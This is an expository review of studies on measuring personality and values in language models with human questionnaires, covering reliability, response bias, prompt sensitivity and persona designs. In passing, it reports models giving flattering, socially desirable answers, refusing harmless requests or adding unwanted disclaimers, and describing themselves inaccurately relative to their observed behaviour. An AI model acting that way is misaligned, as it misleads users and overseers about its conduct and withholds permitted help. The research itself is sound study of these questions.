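Psychologists can't observe extraversion directly in people, so they rely on questionnaires that have passed checks of reliability and validity. Serapio-García and colleagues argue that a language model's scores can be trusted in the same way if they pass the same checks. They released a preprint in 2023, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. In the published version, they claim reliable and valid scores only for "some LLMs under specific prompting configurations".

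### 1,250 simulated respondents

These checks all compare respondents, so they require a group whose members differ. The test of convergent validity, for example, uses Pearson's correlation:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / [√Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × √Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are respondent i's scores on two tests, and x̄ and ȳ are the group averages. If every respondent has the same score on the first test, every xᵢ − x̄ is zero and the formula becomes 0/0, which is undefined. Alpha is also undefined when every respondent has the same total score, because it divides by the variance of that score.

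A model without a persona comes close to this situation. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the BFI-2, a 60-item update of the BFI. The models gave the same answer to most items every time, even at a higher temperature, which makes output more random. Randomness would be little help anyway, because if runs differed only by chance, a run that scored high on one extraversion test would be no more likely to score high on a second, and the correlation would be close to zero.

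Persona prompts create differences between simulated respondents that persist from test to test. Serapio-García and colleagues took their 50 biographies from an existing collection of dialogues. One describes somebody who loves mushroom ravioli, has never met their father and works in an animal shelter. Combining each biography with five opening phrases, such as "Thinking about the statement", and five explanations of the rating scale gives 1,250 simulated respondents. For each one, the model rates 419 items: all of the IPIP-NEO and the BFI, and 75 from 11 scales for related characteristics. It sees one item at a time without its earlier answers, so it can't use them to stay consistent.

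The figure of 1,250 overstates the study's independent information, because 25 respondents share each biography and differ only in the wording of the question. Most biographies mention jobs, hobbies and family, but a few describe temperament. One includes "I'm usually very shy", and another describes a person with depression and anxiety who rarely goes out. A few biographies like these could produce much of the correlation between two tests, and a more varied set of biographies would tend to raise that correlation.

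### Results for 18 models

Serapio-García and colleagues set their standards before interpreting the scores. Alpha and two other reliability coefficients each had to reach 0.70. The correlation between IPIP-NEO and BFI scores for the same trait had to average at least 0.60. For discriminant validity, that average also had to exceed the average correlation between different traits by at least 0.40.

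Twelve of the 18 models were instruction-tuned, and the other six were base models. The table places each base model beside its tuned version.

| Tuned model | Same-trait correlation | Lead over other traits | Base version: same-trait correlation | Base version: lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 0.69 | 0.23 | – | – |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | 0.87 | 0.41 | 0.05 | −0.24 |
| Flan-PaLMChilla 62B | 0.87 | 0.48 | – | – |
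| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.51 | – | – |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 0.59 | 0.15 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 0.82 | 0.29 | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.28 | – | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.81 | 0.43 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.48 | – | – |

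Seven of the 12 tuned models meet both standards, and no base model meets either. Reliability differs in the same way. On the IPIP-NEO, alpha across the five traits ranges from 0.95 to 0.98 for Flan-PaLM 540B, from 0.95 to 0.97 for GPT-4o, and from −0.55 to 0.67 for the base model PaLM 62B. A negative alpha means that responses to items for the same trait tend to be negatively correlated.

The contrast between base and tuned models is the best evidence in the study. Both answered the same items for the same biographies, and the researchers scored them the same way, so the questionnaire and the biographies can't produce orderly scores on their own. Larger tuned models also tended to do better than smaller ones from the same family. Serapio-García and colleagues suggest that the abilities behind instruction following and language comprehension also help a model emulate traits. If so, the contrast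 partly shows which models can take the test at all. That supports a claim about how well a model simulates people more than a claim that it has a personality of its own.

The discriminant results are weaker than the convergent ones. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the two questionnaires agree closely on each trait, but scores for different traits also have an average absolute correlation of 0.55. A model would produce this pattern if its answers partly reflected how admirable each persona seemed. GPT-4o passes the discriminant test, but its scores for different traits still correlate at 0.42, while the Big Five correlate only weakly in people.

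Sühr and colleagues question whether high reliability means anything here. They used the same kind of biographies with the BFI-2 and also found high alphas, averaging 0.90 for GPT-4 when it saw one item at a time. But alpha is only meaningful if the items reflect a single trait. To test that, they used confirmatory factor analysis, which measures how well answers fit a proposed set of traits. On one common index of fit, 0.95 counts as acceptable. With a single factor for each trait, GPT-4's answers scored 0.74 and human answers 0.79. When they divided each trait into its three facets, the human score rose to 0.90 and GPT-4's fell to 0.50. The items also fall into five clean groups, one for each trait, in human answers but not in those of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Llama 2.

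Serapio-García and colleagues consider their data unsuitable for a conventional factor analysis because the same few personas recur throughout. In an exploratory version, more than 72% of IPIP-NEO items grouped with the expected trait for Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, but fewer than 45% did for Llama 2-Chat 7B and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct. Neither this result nor that of Sühr and colleagues is conclusive, because the two teams used different questionnaires and mostly different models, and Sühr and colleagues had only 100 simulated respondents per model. Both teams agree that a high alpha isn't enough to establish validity.

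The newest of the study's 18 models, a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, is now old. The study didn't test newer models, but they may well do better, since scores improved with model size and instruction tuning.

### Links to emotions, aggression, creativity and values

Two questionnaires about the same trait often contain nearly the same questions, so agreement between them is a fairly easy test. The 11 related scales provide a harder test. Extraversion should correlate with positive emotion, neuroticism with negative emotion, agreeableness with lower aggression, and openness with creativity.

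In people, conscientiousness correlates with valuing achievement, conformity and security. Flan-PaLM 540B's scores showed the same pattern, with correlations of 0.74, 0.73 and 0.59. The biographies that led the model to describe an organised, responsible person also led it to describe someone who cares about success, rules and safety. Tuned versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Mixtral reproduced this pattern better than their base versions. Larger models weren't consistently better, and Llama 2-Chat 7B showed a stronger link between conscientiousness and achievement than the larger Llama 2-Chat models.

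This test has two weaknesses. All three values should correlate positively with conscientiousness, and the scale that measures them has no reverse-keyed items, so a persona that made the model more likely to answer "like me" would raise all three together. A stricter test would add values that should have little or no link to conscientiousness. The study also counts a correlation as a success if it matches or exceeds the human one, but a much stronger correlation than people show could mean that the model is filling in a stereotype.

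Items on different scales also share vocabulary, which alone could create correlations between them. *From Five Dimensions to Many* offers some evidence against that explanation. In the study, models received the Big Five answers of 816 real people and answered nine other psychological scales as each person. The pattern of correlations between scales closely matched that in the human data (R² above 0.89, where 1 is a perfect match). Predictions based only on similarity of meaning did much worse. Using real people's answers also meant the researchers didn't have to invent the variation between respondents. The result shows that models have learned a good deal about how human traits go together.

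### One value as an anchor

In *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (2024), Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues tested whether models reproduce the relations among values in Schwartz's theory. They used a 57-item revision of the PVQ that divides the ten values into 19 narrower ones, with three items each. Six models answered all the items in a single prompt, 300 times for each type of persona. The comparison data came from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups.

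Their main prompt, the Value Anchor, tells the model to answer as a person with one important value. The researchers took the descriptions from another values questionnaire, so an anchor such as "obeying all rules and laws" refers to a value on the test without repeating an item. They compared it with four alternatives:

- the questionnaire instructions with no persona
- a random age, gender, occupation and hobby
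- a two- or three-sentence persona that the model had written
- a title and surname

Most prompts gave a human-like ranking, with benevolence near the top and power near the bottom. But a model could match the average ranking without combining values as people do. Rozen and colleagues therefore calculated how strongly each pair of values correlated across runs and drew a map on which highly correlated values lie close together. Human answers produce a rough circle. The researchers aligned each model's map with the human one and added up the squared distances that remained, so a score of 0 would be a perfect match. These are the results at a temperature of 0.7:

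| Model | No persona | Value Anchor | Demographics | Written persona | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

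Without a persona, the models' answers mostly lack the structure of human values. They either barely vary between runs or are inconsistent across items about the same value. With the anchor, every model comes close to the circular structure of values found in humans.

Rozen and colleagues explain this by looking at how an anchor affects the other 18 values. The anchored value gets the highest score, its neighbours on the circle score almost as high, and the values opposite score lowest. A sine wave fits the curve well for most of the models. Suppose the fit were perfect, with θ as a value's angle on the circle and φ as the anchor's:

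score = a + b × cos(θ − φ)

If the anchors are evenly spaced, the correlation between two values at angles θ₁ and θ₂ is then exactly cos(θ₁ − θ₂). With 19 values, neighbours are about 19 degrees apart and would correlate at 0.95, values 90 degrees apart at 0, and opposite values at −1. So the circular map follows from the curve and the researchers' choice to place anchors around the whole circle. The curve itself is the informative finding, because the prompt mentions only one value and the model fills in the rest as a human respondent might.

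The other columns are arguably better evidence for validity. A written persona might describe an ambitious marketing manager who loves spending time with friends, without listing any values. Such personas worked as well as the anchor for GPT-4, and demographic details worked slightly better for Gemma 2 27B. These prompts are less dependable, though, and for Llama 3.1 8B the written personas did no better than no persona.

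An anchor also has to do more than name a value. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) added only a value's name, such as "universalism", to items from the PVQ-21. Names of unrelated values changed the answers more than the name of the relevant one, and the researchers concluded that they couldn't steer the models to Schwartz's values. The name alone doesn't tell the model to answer as a person who holds the value, which may explain why these results differ from Rozen's.

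In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) extended the anchor method to seven models, including the newer Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B. Their prompts describe a person who "greatly values" one of the ten basic values and explain what that value involves. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match with the human map, the models scored between 0.71 and 0.88. Newer models didn't consistently score higher, and Flan-T5-XXL, from 2022, scored about the same as GPT-OSS-120B.

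They also compared how values correlate with self-reported behaviour, such as donating to charity, in models and in human studies. Agreement between the two sets of correlations averaged 0.59 when the prompt described the value and 0.42 when the model had to infer the value from a completed PVQ in the prompt. Some of the human-like structure therefore depends on stating the value outright.

### Who the respondent is

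When a person fills in a questionnaire, the score describes that person. Sühr and colleagues point out that researchers haven't agreed on what a language model's score describes. GPT-4 could be one individual whose answers vary slightly, or a population from which each prompt draws a different member. Some researchers now treat the respondent's identity as a variable to test. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), models answered 45 questionnaires as themselves, as a simulated human, and with the respondent's identity left open.

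The statistics in this section treat a model as a population of personas. They show that scores on different tests change together when the persona changes, but they don't show whether the model's overall level is right. Suppose training adds one point to every persona's extraversion score on both questionnaires, with no score reaching the top of the scale. Every average also rises by one, so each xᵢ − x̄ stays the same, and so do the reliability, convergent and discriminant results. Human questionnaires have the same limitation, but a person's score gets its meaning from comparison with other people, while here the comparison is with other personas in the same model.

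Averaging over the personas doesn't remove the problem, because researchers choose the population. Yehudai and colleagues tried five ways of weighting theirs. Human studies suggest that up to 53% of people have no single dominant value, and using the model without a persona to represent that group gave the closest match to human data. Average similarity rose to 0.83, from 0.79 when the ten values were weighted equally. That difference is small, but choosing shyer or more ambitious biographies could change an average trait score much more.

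Serapio-García and colleagues would probably reply that their claim concerns simulated personality. They call the traits "synthetic" throughout the paper, and in Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025), Serapio-García calls whether models have a personality "a loaded question". On this view, the respondent is the character that a particular model produces under a particular prompt, so the study ought to measure differences between prompts. Similarly, if an actor filled in questionnaires for 50 roles, the scores might describe the roles accurately but reveal little about the actor beyond skill at playing them. Rozen and colleagues similarly conclude from their work on values that a model isn't an individual with coherent priorities, but that suitable prompts can make it produce a population of coherent individuals.

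This reply answers the objection, but it narrows what the scores can support. A company that gives its chatbot a fixed persona could use the method to check whether it comes across as intended. The baseline profile has much less support, since it comes from the one condition where the validation statistics often can't be calculated. The method also doesn't show that a questionnaire can distinguish between models. A test could separate 50 personas within one model and still find little difference between models, so Zierahn and colleagues treat differences between models as a separate research question.

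Serapio-García and colleagues also propose a more ambitious use for the scores, auditing models for toxic behaviour before release. Auditors would need to test the model with the prompts that the finished product will use, and the scores would have to predict what the model does. Agreement among questionnaires couldn't show whether they do, so the researchers checked the scores against social media posts that the models wrote. Serapio-García told Cambridge Judge Business School that a chatbot can describe itself as very agreeable and still behave aggressively in real tasks with the same prompts.

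## The case that the scores are products of the questionnaire

The neuroticism scale of the IPIP-NEO includes "I worry about things" and the reverse-keyed item "I keep my cool". A respondent who strongly agrees with both contradicts themselves, but their scores on the two items average an unremarkable 3. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) argue that most of the apparent personality differences between language models are differences in how the models use the rating scale.

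They attribute this to response bias, a tendency to choose one end of the scale, or one labelled option, regardless of the item's content. People have this bias too. Its best-known form is acquiescence, a habit of agreeing with any assertion. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate of around 10% for the effect in human surveys.

### Separating trait from bias

Meyer and colleagues write respondent i's rating of item j as:

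x_ij = m + k_j(θ_i − m) + b_i + ε_ij

Here m is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a five-point scale), θ_i is the respondent's trait level, b_i is the respondent's bias and ε_ij is random noise. The keying k_j is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. Without noise, a respondent with a trait level of 4 and no bias rates forward-keyed items 4 and reverse-keyed items 2. A bias of 0.5 raises these ratings to 4.5 and 2.5.

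Averaging over many items removes most of the noise. If F is the mean raw rating of the forward-keyed items and R is the mean raw rating of the reverse-keyed ones, then:

F = θ + b

R = 2m − θ + b

Subtracting one equation from the other cancels the bias, and adding them cancels the trait:

θ = m + (F − R)/2

b = (F + R)/2 − m

Suppose a model's raw means are 4.2 and 3.8. Its trait estimate is 3 + (4.2 − 3.8)/2 = 3.2, which is close to the midpoint, and its bias towards agreement is (4.2 + 3.8)/2 − 3 = 1.0.

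The reported score depends on how many of the items are reverse-keyed. If their proportion is p, recoding and averaging in the usual way gives:

score = θ + (1 − 2p) × b

These ratings give a score of 4.2 on a scale with only forward-keyed items, 3.2 on a balanced scale, and 2.2 on a scale with only reverse-keyed items. If the trait is neuroticism, one researcher could report an anxious model and another a calm one from the same set of answers by selecting different items.

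Meyer and colleagues compared forward-only and reverse-only profiles on 14 scales and tasks that measure personality or attitudes to risk. The average size of the bias was 0.48 for open models and 0.23 for proprietary ones, compared with 0.09 for the average person. The human figure is a demanding standard for a single model because it averages answers from many people, whose opposite leanings partly cancel.

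### Results for 56 models and 20,993 people

To find out why respondents in a group differ, which a bias estimate for one respondent can't show, Meyer and colleagues correlate the forward mean F with the reverse mean R across the group. The correlation is negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait, because those with high forward means have low reverse means. If they differ mainly in bias, both means rise together and the correlation is positive.

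More exactly, when trait and bias are independent, the covariance of F and R is σ_b² − σ_θ², the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait. With enough items to make noise negligible, F and R each have a variance of σ_θ² + σ_b². The correlation is therefore:

ρ = (σ_b² − σ_θ²) / (σ_b² + σ_θ²)

Rearranging gives the share of the variation that comes from bias, which is (1 + ρ)/2.

The researchers gave the IPIP-NEO to 46 open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and to ten proprietary models, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.4. They used no personas and asked each item in a fresh conversation. The human answers came from an existing dataset.

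| Correlation between forward and reverse means | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 models | +0.73 | +0.64 | +0.81 | +0.61 | +0.68 |
| 51 models whose answers varied | +0.63 | +0.57 | +0.74 | +0.55 | +0.59 |
| 20,993 people | −0.73 | −0.74 | −0.75 | −0.69 | −0.82 |

For neuroticism, bias explains (1 + 0.68)/2, or 84%, of the variation between models and (1 − 0.82)/2, or 9%, of the variation between people. Across the five traits, the share is 81–90% for models and 9–16% for people. Five models gave the same number for every item, but the models' correlations stay clearly positive when those five are excluded.

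Response bias can also produce high reliability. Two items with the same keying share both trait and bias, so their covariance is σ_θ² + σ_b². After recoding, two items with opposite keying have a covariance of σ_θ² − σ_b². When bias dominates, a scale with only forward-keyed items looks highly consistent, and adding reverse-keyed items sharply lowers that consistency.

When Meyer and colleagues added 24 scales and tasks about risk, alpha for the models ranged from 0.85 to 0.96 on scales with few or no reverse-keyed items and fell to around zero or below on balanced ones. The correlation between a scale's share of reverse-keyed items and the average correlation among its items was −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people. The pattern held in all ten prompting conditions, which varied whether earlier items stayed in view, how the researchers extracted the answer, and the order of the response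 options. It also held in tasks where the model chose between gambles, because a model that tends to choose the option labelled B looks risk-seeking whenever B is the riskier gamble.

The cause of the bias is still unknown. Some of the 56 models lean towards disagreement, though one might expect training models to please users to make them all lean towards agreement.

This test can't detect a separate problem, a preference for flattering answers. A model that always gave the flattering answer would agree with "I keep my cool" and disagree with "I worry about things", as a calm respondent would. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that such a preference would appear in their analysis as trait variance.

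### One dimension instead of five

Zierahn and colleagues' study of 244 models fills part of this gap. They first assessed whether the items in five Big Five questionnaires suited language models, and found that the original human items did not but items adapted for models could. They then gave the best questionnaire to models from 49 families and found the very small differences between models described earlier. Four of the five traits were almost indistinguishable from one another, with correlations of at least 0.92. Comparisons of base and instruction-tuned versions suggested that alignment training moves scores towards socially desirable traits.

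A single tendency to give desirable answers would produce both of these last results, although a shared response bias could also contribute to the high correlations. Meyer and colleagues' figure of 81–90% is a share of the variation between models, and Zierahn and colleagues found very little such variation. If both are right, bias accounts for most of a small amount of variation. This combined reading is tentative because the two teams used different questionnaires and sets of models.

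Some of the same researchers make a conceptual case as well. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Aren't Human*, list six defining features of a personality trait:

- it is an internal disposition
- it is stable over time
- it is consistent across situations
- it distinguishes individuals
- it predicts behaviour
- it summarises behaviour in an appropriate way

They conclude from the literature that language models' test scores do not fully meet any of them. Part of their evidence on consistency is that persona prompts easily change the scores. Someone who regards each persona as a separate respondent would reject that inference, because replacing one respondent with another doesn't show how consistent either of them is. The case for inconsistency is stronger when the score changes even though the persona stays the same.

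### Question order, prompt wording and conversation

Reordering the questions can be enough to change a model's scores. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026) gave models the BFI and a questionnaire on manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy in 250 random orders, with the temperature set to 0 to minimize randomness. Larger models were steadier, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 points on individual questions. Reasoning before answering usually increased the variation, because models produced different justifications on different runs.

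Personas had mixed effects. A Buddhist monk persona gave steadier answers than the standard assistant, and a persona based on the diagnostic criteria for schizophrenia gave less steady ones.

If each of a trait's nine questions has a standard deviation of 0.3 and their changes are independent, the standard deviation of their average is only about 0.1. The changes may not be independent, because the models could see their earlier answers and an early answer might pull several later ones in the same direction. Either way, variation of this size could easily reverse a comparison between two models a few tenths of a point apart, but it is far too small to explain persona shifts of nearly three points. Asking each item in a fresh conversation avoids the effect of order.

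In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) compared the effect of changing the persona with the effect of changes that shouldn't matter. For each of five personas from an existing dataset, they prepared five versions each of the persona's wording, the task instruction, the questionnaire item and the symbols for the answer options, such as 1–5 or A–E. Combining these gave 625 equivalent prompts for each persona and item. They ran the prompts on 13 small open models with up to 14 billion parameters and recorded the probability of each rating.

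Equivalent prompts moved the answers by about half a point to a full point on average. In most models, the instruction and the option symbols mattered more than the wording of the persona or the item. The researchers then calculated how much of the explained variation came from these artifacts:

artifact share = variation explained by the four irrelevant components / variation explained by all five components

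If the persona explained 20% of the variation in answers to an item and the four irrelevant components together explained 30%, the artifact share would be 60%. The persona's influence generally grew with model size, but even in the 14-billion-parameter models the artifact share was above 50% for many BFI items.

These results are a serious warning for anyone who uses a small model with a single prompt. They are less informative about the personas in a high-low design. Schwager and colleagues note that their persona descriptions may contain little information about the traits, while a prompt that says "extremely anxious" contains a great deal and would probably explain much more of the variation. The study also didn't include large proprietary models. The researchers suggest, but didn't test, the obvious remedy of averaging each persona's answers over many equivalent prompts.

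*Beyond Persona Prompting* proposes a different way to avoid sensitivity to persona wording. It replaces the written persona with a set of continuous numbers that the model learns from human trait scores, so there is no description to rephrase.

For values, the concern about stability goes back at least to *Stick to your Role!* (2024), which gave models the PVQ after simulated conversations on different topics. It measured both rank-order and ipsative stability. Rank-order stability measures whether personas stay in the same order in how much they value something, such as power, when the conversation changes. Ipsative stability measures whether one respondent's values stay in the same order. Models that simulated personas had low rank-order stability, and it fell further as the conversations grew longer.

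This result concerns differences between personas, which the case for validity relies on. If the ranking of personas depends on what they have just been talking about, a high correlation between two questionnaires in fresh conversations may not carry over to a long chat. However, the models tested, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, are now several generations old, and some families were already much more stable than others.

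### Three replies

One reply is that psychologists solved response bias long ago by balancing forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. On the IPIP-NEO, the share of reverse-keyed items (p) is between 40% and 60% for each trait, so the factor (1 − 2p) lies between −0.2 and +0.2, and at most a fifth of a model's bias enters its score. The figure of 81–90% therefore describes the raw ratings, not the final scores on this questionnaire. On the PVQ, centring similarly corrects for bias if the bias is the same for all ten values.

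Balancing can't create trait differences that aren't there, though. Once the bias cancels, the 56 models have similar scores, which reveal little about how the models differ. Balancing also assumes that the model interprets reverse-keyed items correctly and only favors one end of the scale too much.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) found in *Probable but Not Valid* that some models misread some questionnaire items. The study included 14 "decision models", which return a probability for each point on the answer scale instead of generating text. One of them, Microsoft-Decision-1, averaged 3.86 on "I usually resist new ideas", while people averaged 1.86. It answered most negated statements as if they were positive.

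Suppose such a model simulates a respondent whose true trait level is 4. It correctly answers 4 on the forward-keyed items but also answers 4 on the reverse-keyed items, where it should answer 2. A balanced scale then yields 3, while the forward-keyed items alone would yield the correct 4. Misread negation doesn't explain the results of Meyer and colleagues, because their correlations barely changed when they left out reverse-keyed items that contained a negation.

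As another remedy, they suggest keeping the wording of the items and reversing the response scale for half of them, but nobody has tested this yet.

The evidence partly supports another reply, that the bias is a weakness of poor models and will disappear as models improve. Proprietary models were less biased than open ones, significantly so for agreeableness and neuroticism. Their typical bias matched that of individual people on agreeableness and conscientiousness but was about twice as large on openness and extraversion. Among the open models, size was only weakly correlated with bias (−0.14 to −0.25), and the correlations were not statistically significant. Ten proprietary models are also too few to establish a trend, and newer releases have replaced some of them.

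Newer models aren't always better simulated respondents either. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė gave 47 text-generating models profiles of real Lithuanian employees and scored how closely the simulated answers resembled the human data. In eight of ten product lines, the newest release scored lower than the most recent one in the researchers' earlier audit. The newer models tended to give narrower, more uniform answers. Resemblance to human data is a different measure from response bias, and no difference between the two groups of models remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The results are therefore only weak evidence of a decline, though they do count against assuming steady improvement.

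The most ambitious reply is that questionnaires written for humans contain the wrong questions for language models. An item about enjoying parties makes little sense for a chatbot, so poor results might reflect the items rather than the models. Adapting existing items has helped only in part. Zierahn and colleagues adapted the content of items to suit language models, but the differences between models remained small. Tosato and colleagues replaced items such as "Is depressed, blue" with ones such as "Focuses on negative aspects", and found that the adapted questionnaires gave no steadier results than the originals.

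A third approach still measures human traits but changes the answer format. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) makes the model choose between roughly equally flattering statements about different traits, so a preference for flattering answers no longer favours either statement.

In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) started from behaviours that vary between chatbots, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. Contreras wrote 300 items, gave each one to 25 models 30 times, and looked for items whose answers rose and fell together. This gave five factors: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. They reappeared when Contreras repeated the analysis on the other half of the runs, and alpha was at least 0.93 for each.

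To test whether the scores described anything outside the questionnaire, Contreras collected 2,500 answers to ordinary user requests. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of them on the same five factors. The correlation between the models' questionnaire scores and their human ratings averaged only 0.09. It was highest for verbosity, at 0.40, but with only 25 models, even that could be due to chance. For guardedness, the factor with the most reliable human ratings, it was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

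Items written for models can give reliable scores that hardly predict how people see the models' behaviour. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung et al., 2026) found a similar mismatch with tests of sexism, racism and morality written for humans, so the problem isn't specific to one kind of questionnaire.

The high alphas don't rule out response bias either. Contreras wrote about half of the rating items as reverse-keyed, but the scoring set each retained item's direction from the factor analysis. If a bias made a forward-keyed and a reverse-keyed item rise together, this procedure could count their agreement as consistency. Meyer and colleagues' test would require scoring the items by their original keying.

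### Differences between models and differences between personas

Meyer and colleagues' variance figures all come from models without personas. They treat each model as one respondent because they consider its default behaviour the most important in use, and they list the absence of persona prompts as a limitation. The case for validity rests on comparisons between personas within one model, so both findings can be true.

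As an example with invented numbers, suppose that across models without personas, the standard deviation is 0.2 for the trait and 0.4 for the bias. The variances are then 0.04 and 0.16, so bias accounts for 80% of the variation, and the forward–reverse correlation is +0.60. If one of those models is given many personas, some shy and some outgoing, the standard deviation of the trait might rise to 1.0 while that of the bias stays at 0.4. Bias then accounts for 0.16/1.16, or 14%, of the variation, and the correlation is −0.72, about the same as in people.

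Whether real personas behave like this is an empirical question, and the forward–reverse test could answer it. For a single persona prompt, the equations above divide the shift into two parts, with Δ standing for the change from baseline:

Δθ = (ΔF − ΔR)/2

Δb = (ΔF + ΔR)/2

Suppose an anxious persona raises the mean for forward-keyed neuroticism items from 2.0 to 4.8. If the mean for reverse-keyed items falls from 4.2 to 1.4, the trait estimate has risen by 2.8 and the bias hasn't changed. If the reverse mean falls only to 4.0, the trait estimate has risen by 1.5 and the bias by 1.3. The forward-keyed mean is the same in both cases, so researchers couldn't distinguish them using a questionnaire without reverse-keyed items.

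Researchers would need to report the bias for each persona as well as the correlation across personas, because a bias that all personas share leaves the correlation unchanged. Bias is also harder to detect with extreme personas, because ratings near 5 can't rise much further. A model that only matches the word "anxious" to the questionnaire items would pass the test as easily as one that simulates an anxious person well.

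No published study appears to have run this test on personas that differ in trait level, but some results come close. Sühr and colleagues first measured "agree bias", which is twice the bias defined above, in models without personas. It was 0.6 for GPT-4 and about 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, compared with an average near zero in about a million people. They then tested whether answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items moved in opposite directions across their biographical personas. The answers did so to a limited extent in GPT-4 and not at all in the other two models. This is evidence against a simple trait interpretation, but all three models are old, and few of the biographies describe temperament.

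More recent evidence points the other way. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, gave the BFI to 11 models, once with 30 different characters and once varying only technical settings and general instructions. After reverse-scoring, average alpha for the five traits was between 0.79 and 0.86 with the characters, close to human levels, and between 0.24 and 0.72 without them. Response bias alone can't produce a high alpha on a well-balanced scale, because it makes items with opposite keying disagree. The characters must therefore have created differences consistent with the keying, at least for traits with enough reverse-keyed items. For the same reason, bias alone can't explain the very high alphas that Serapio-García and colleagues obtained with the nearly balanced IPIP-NEO.

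Even when models answer forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items differently, the difference may be weaker than in people. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used employee profiles that gave facts such as age, education and position but no trait levels. Every model separated forward-keyed from reverse-keyed items less sharply than the employees did, and the typical text-generating model leaned towards agreement by about a fifth of a human standard deviation. In *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), the Qwen model that best matched the human distribution of answers in one Big Five dataset gave contradictory answers to opposing items most often in another, at a rate of 0.24 against 0.08 for people.

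The missing test would need little new data. Researchers who kept their item-level ratings can calculate each persona's mean rating on forward-keyed items and on reverse-keyed items, then use the two means to calculate what share of each persona shift is bias.

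## The case for comparing only high and low personas

Many researchers use persona prompts to find out whether a trait affects something else, such as how often a model answers correctly or whether it gives way in an argument. They don't need an exact trait score for this. A high-low design only needs two personas that differ clearly in the trait, and ideally in little else.

### Building the comparison

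The first step is to choose words for the trait, often from the list of opposed adjectives that Serapio-García and colleagues assembled. For conscientiousness, the part of the list in *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) pairs "messy" with "orderly", "lazy" with "hardworking" and "careless" with "thorough".

The researcher then writes one persona from each side. Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026), in *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, give this pair for extraversion:

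- High: "You are a highly extroverted person: energetic, sociable, talkative, and enthusiastic"
- Low: "You are an introverted person: reserved, quiet, and reflective"

Only the high prompt has an intensifier, and it has one more adjective than the low prompt, so the two aren't exact opposites. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (Fitz, Romero and colleagues, 2025) uses a stronger and more symmetrical format. Its low-conscientiousness persona is described with ten adjectives, each preceded by "extremely", such as "extremely unsure, extremely messy, extremely irresponsible". The high version uses the opposite adjectives with the same qualifier.

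Researchers also have to decide how to set the other four traits. *Do AI Personas Grow?* keeps them moderate in each of its ten personality types. The paper uses personas written from scratch because a fictional character would bring in a plot, cultural stereotypes and fans' interpretations. *MASCOT* (2026), which tests a system of companion chatbots, uses the same ten-profile layout for its simulated users. *Learning dynamics from online-offline systems of LLM agents* (2026) instead randomly sets each agent high or low on all five traits, which allows 32 combinations.

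Setting a trait to "moderate" can itself change the model's score on that trait. When Fitz and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 for medium conscientiousness, its score fell from 4.05 to about 3. A persona with high extraversion and four moderate traits may therefore differ from the baseline on all five. Comparing the high-extraversion persona with the low one avoids this problem, because both have the same moderate settings for the other four traits.

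Next, the researcher gives both personas a questionnaire to check that the prompts worked. Fitz and colleagues used the IPIP-NEO and published the changes from baseline, which convert to these scores for GPT-4.1:

| Trait | Low persona | Baseline | High persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 1.10 | 3.95 | 4.93 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.10 | 4.05 | 5.00 |
| Extraversion | 1.00 | 3.45 | 5.00 |
| Agreeableness | 1.00 | 4.13 | 4.92 |
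| Neuroticism | 1.18 | 2.47 | 4.87 |

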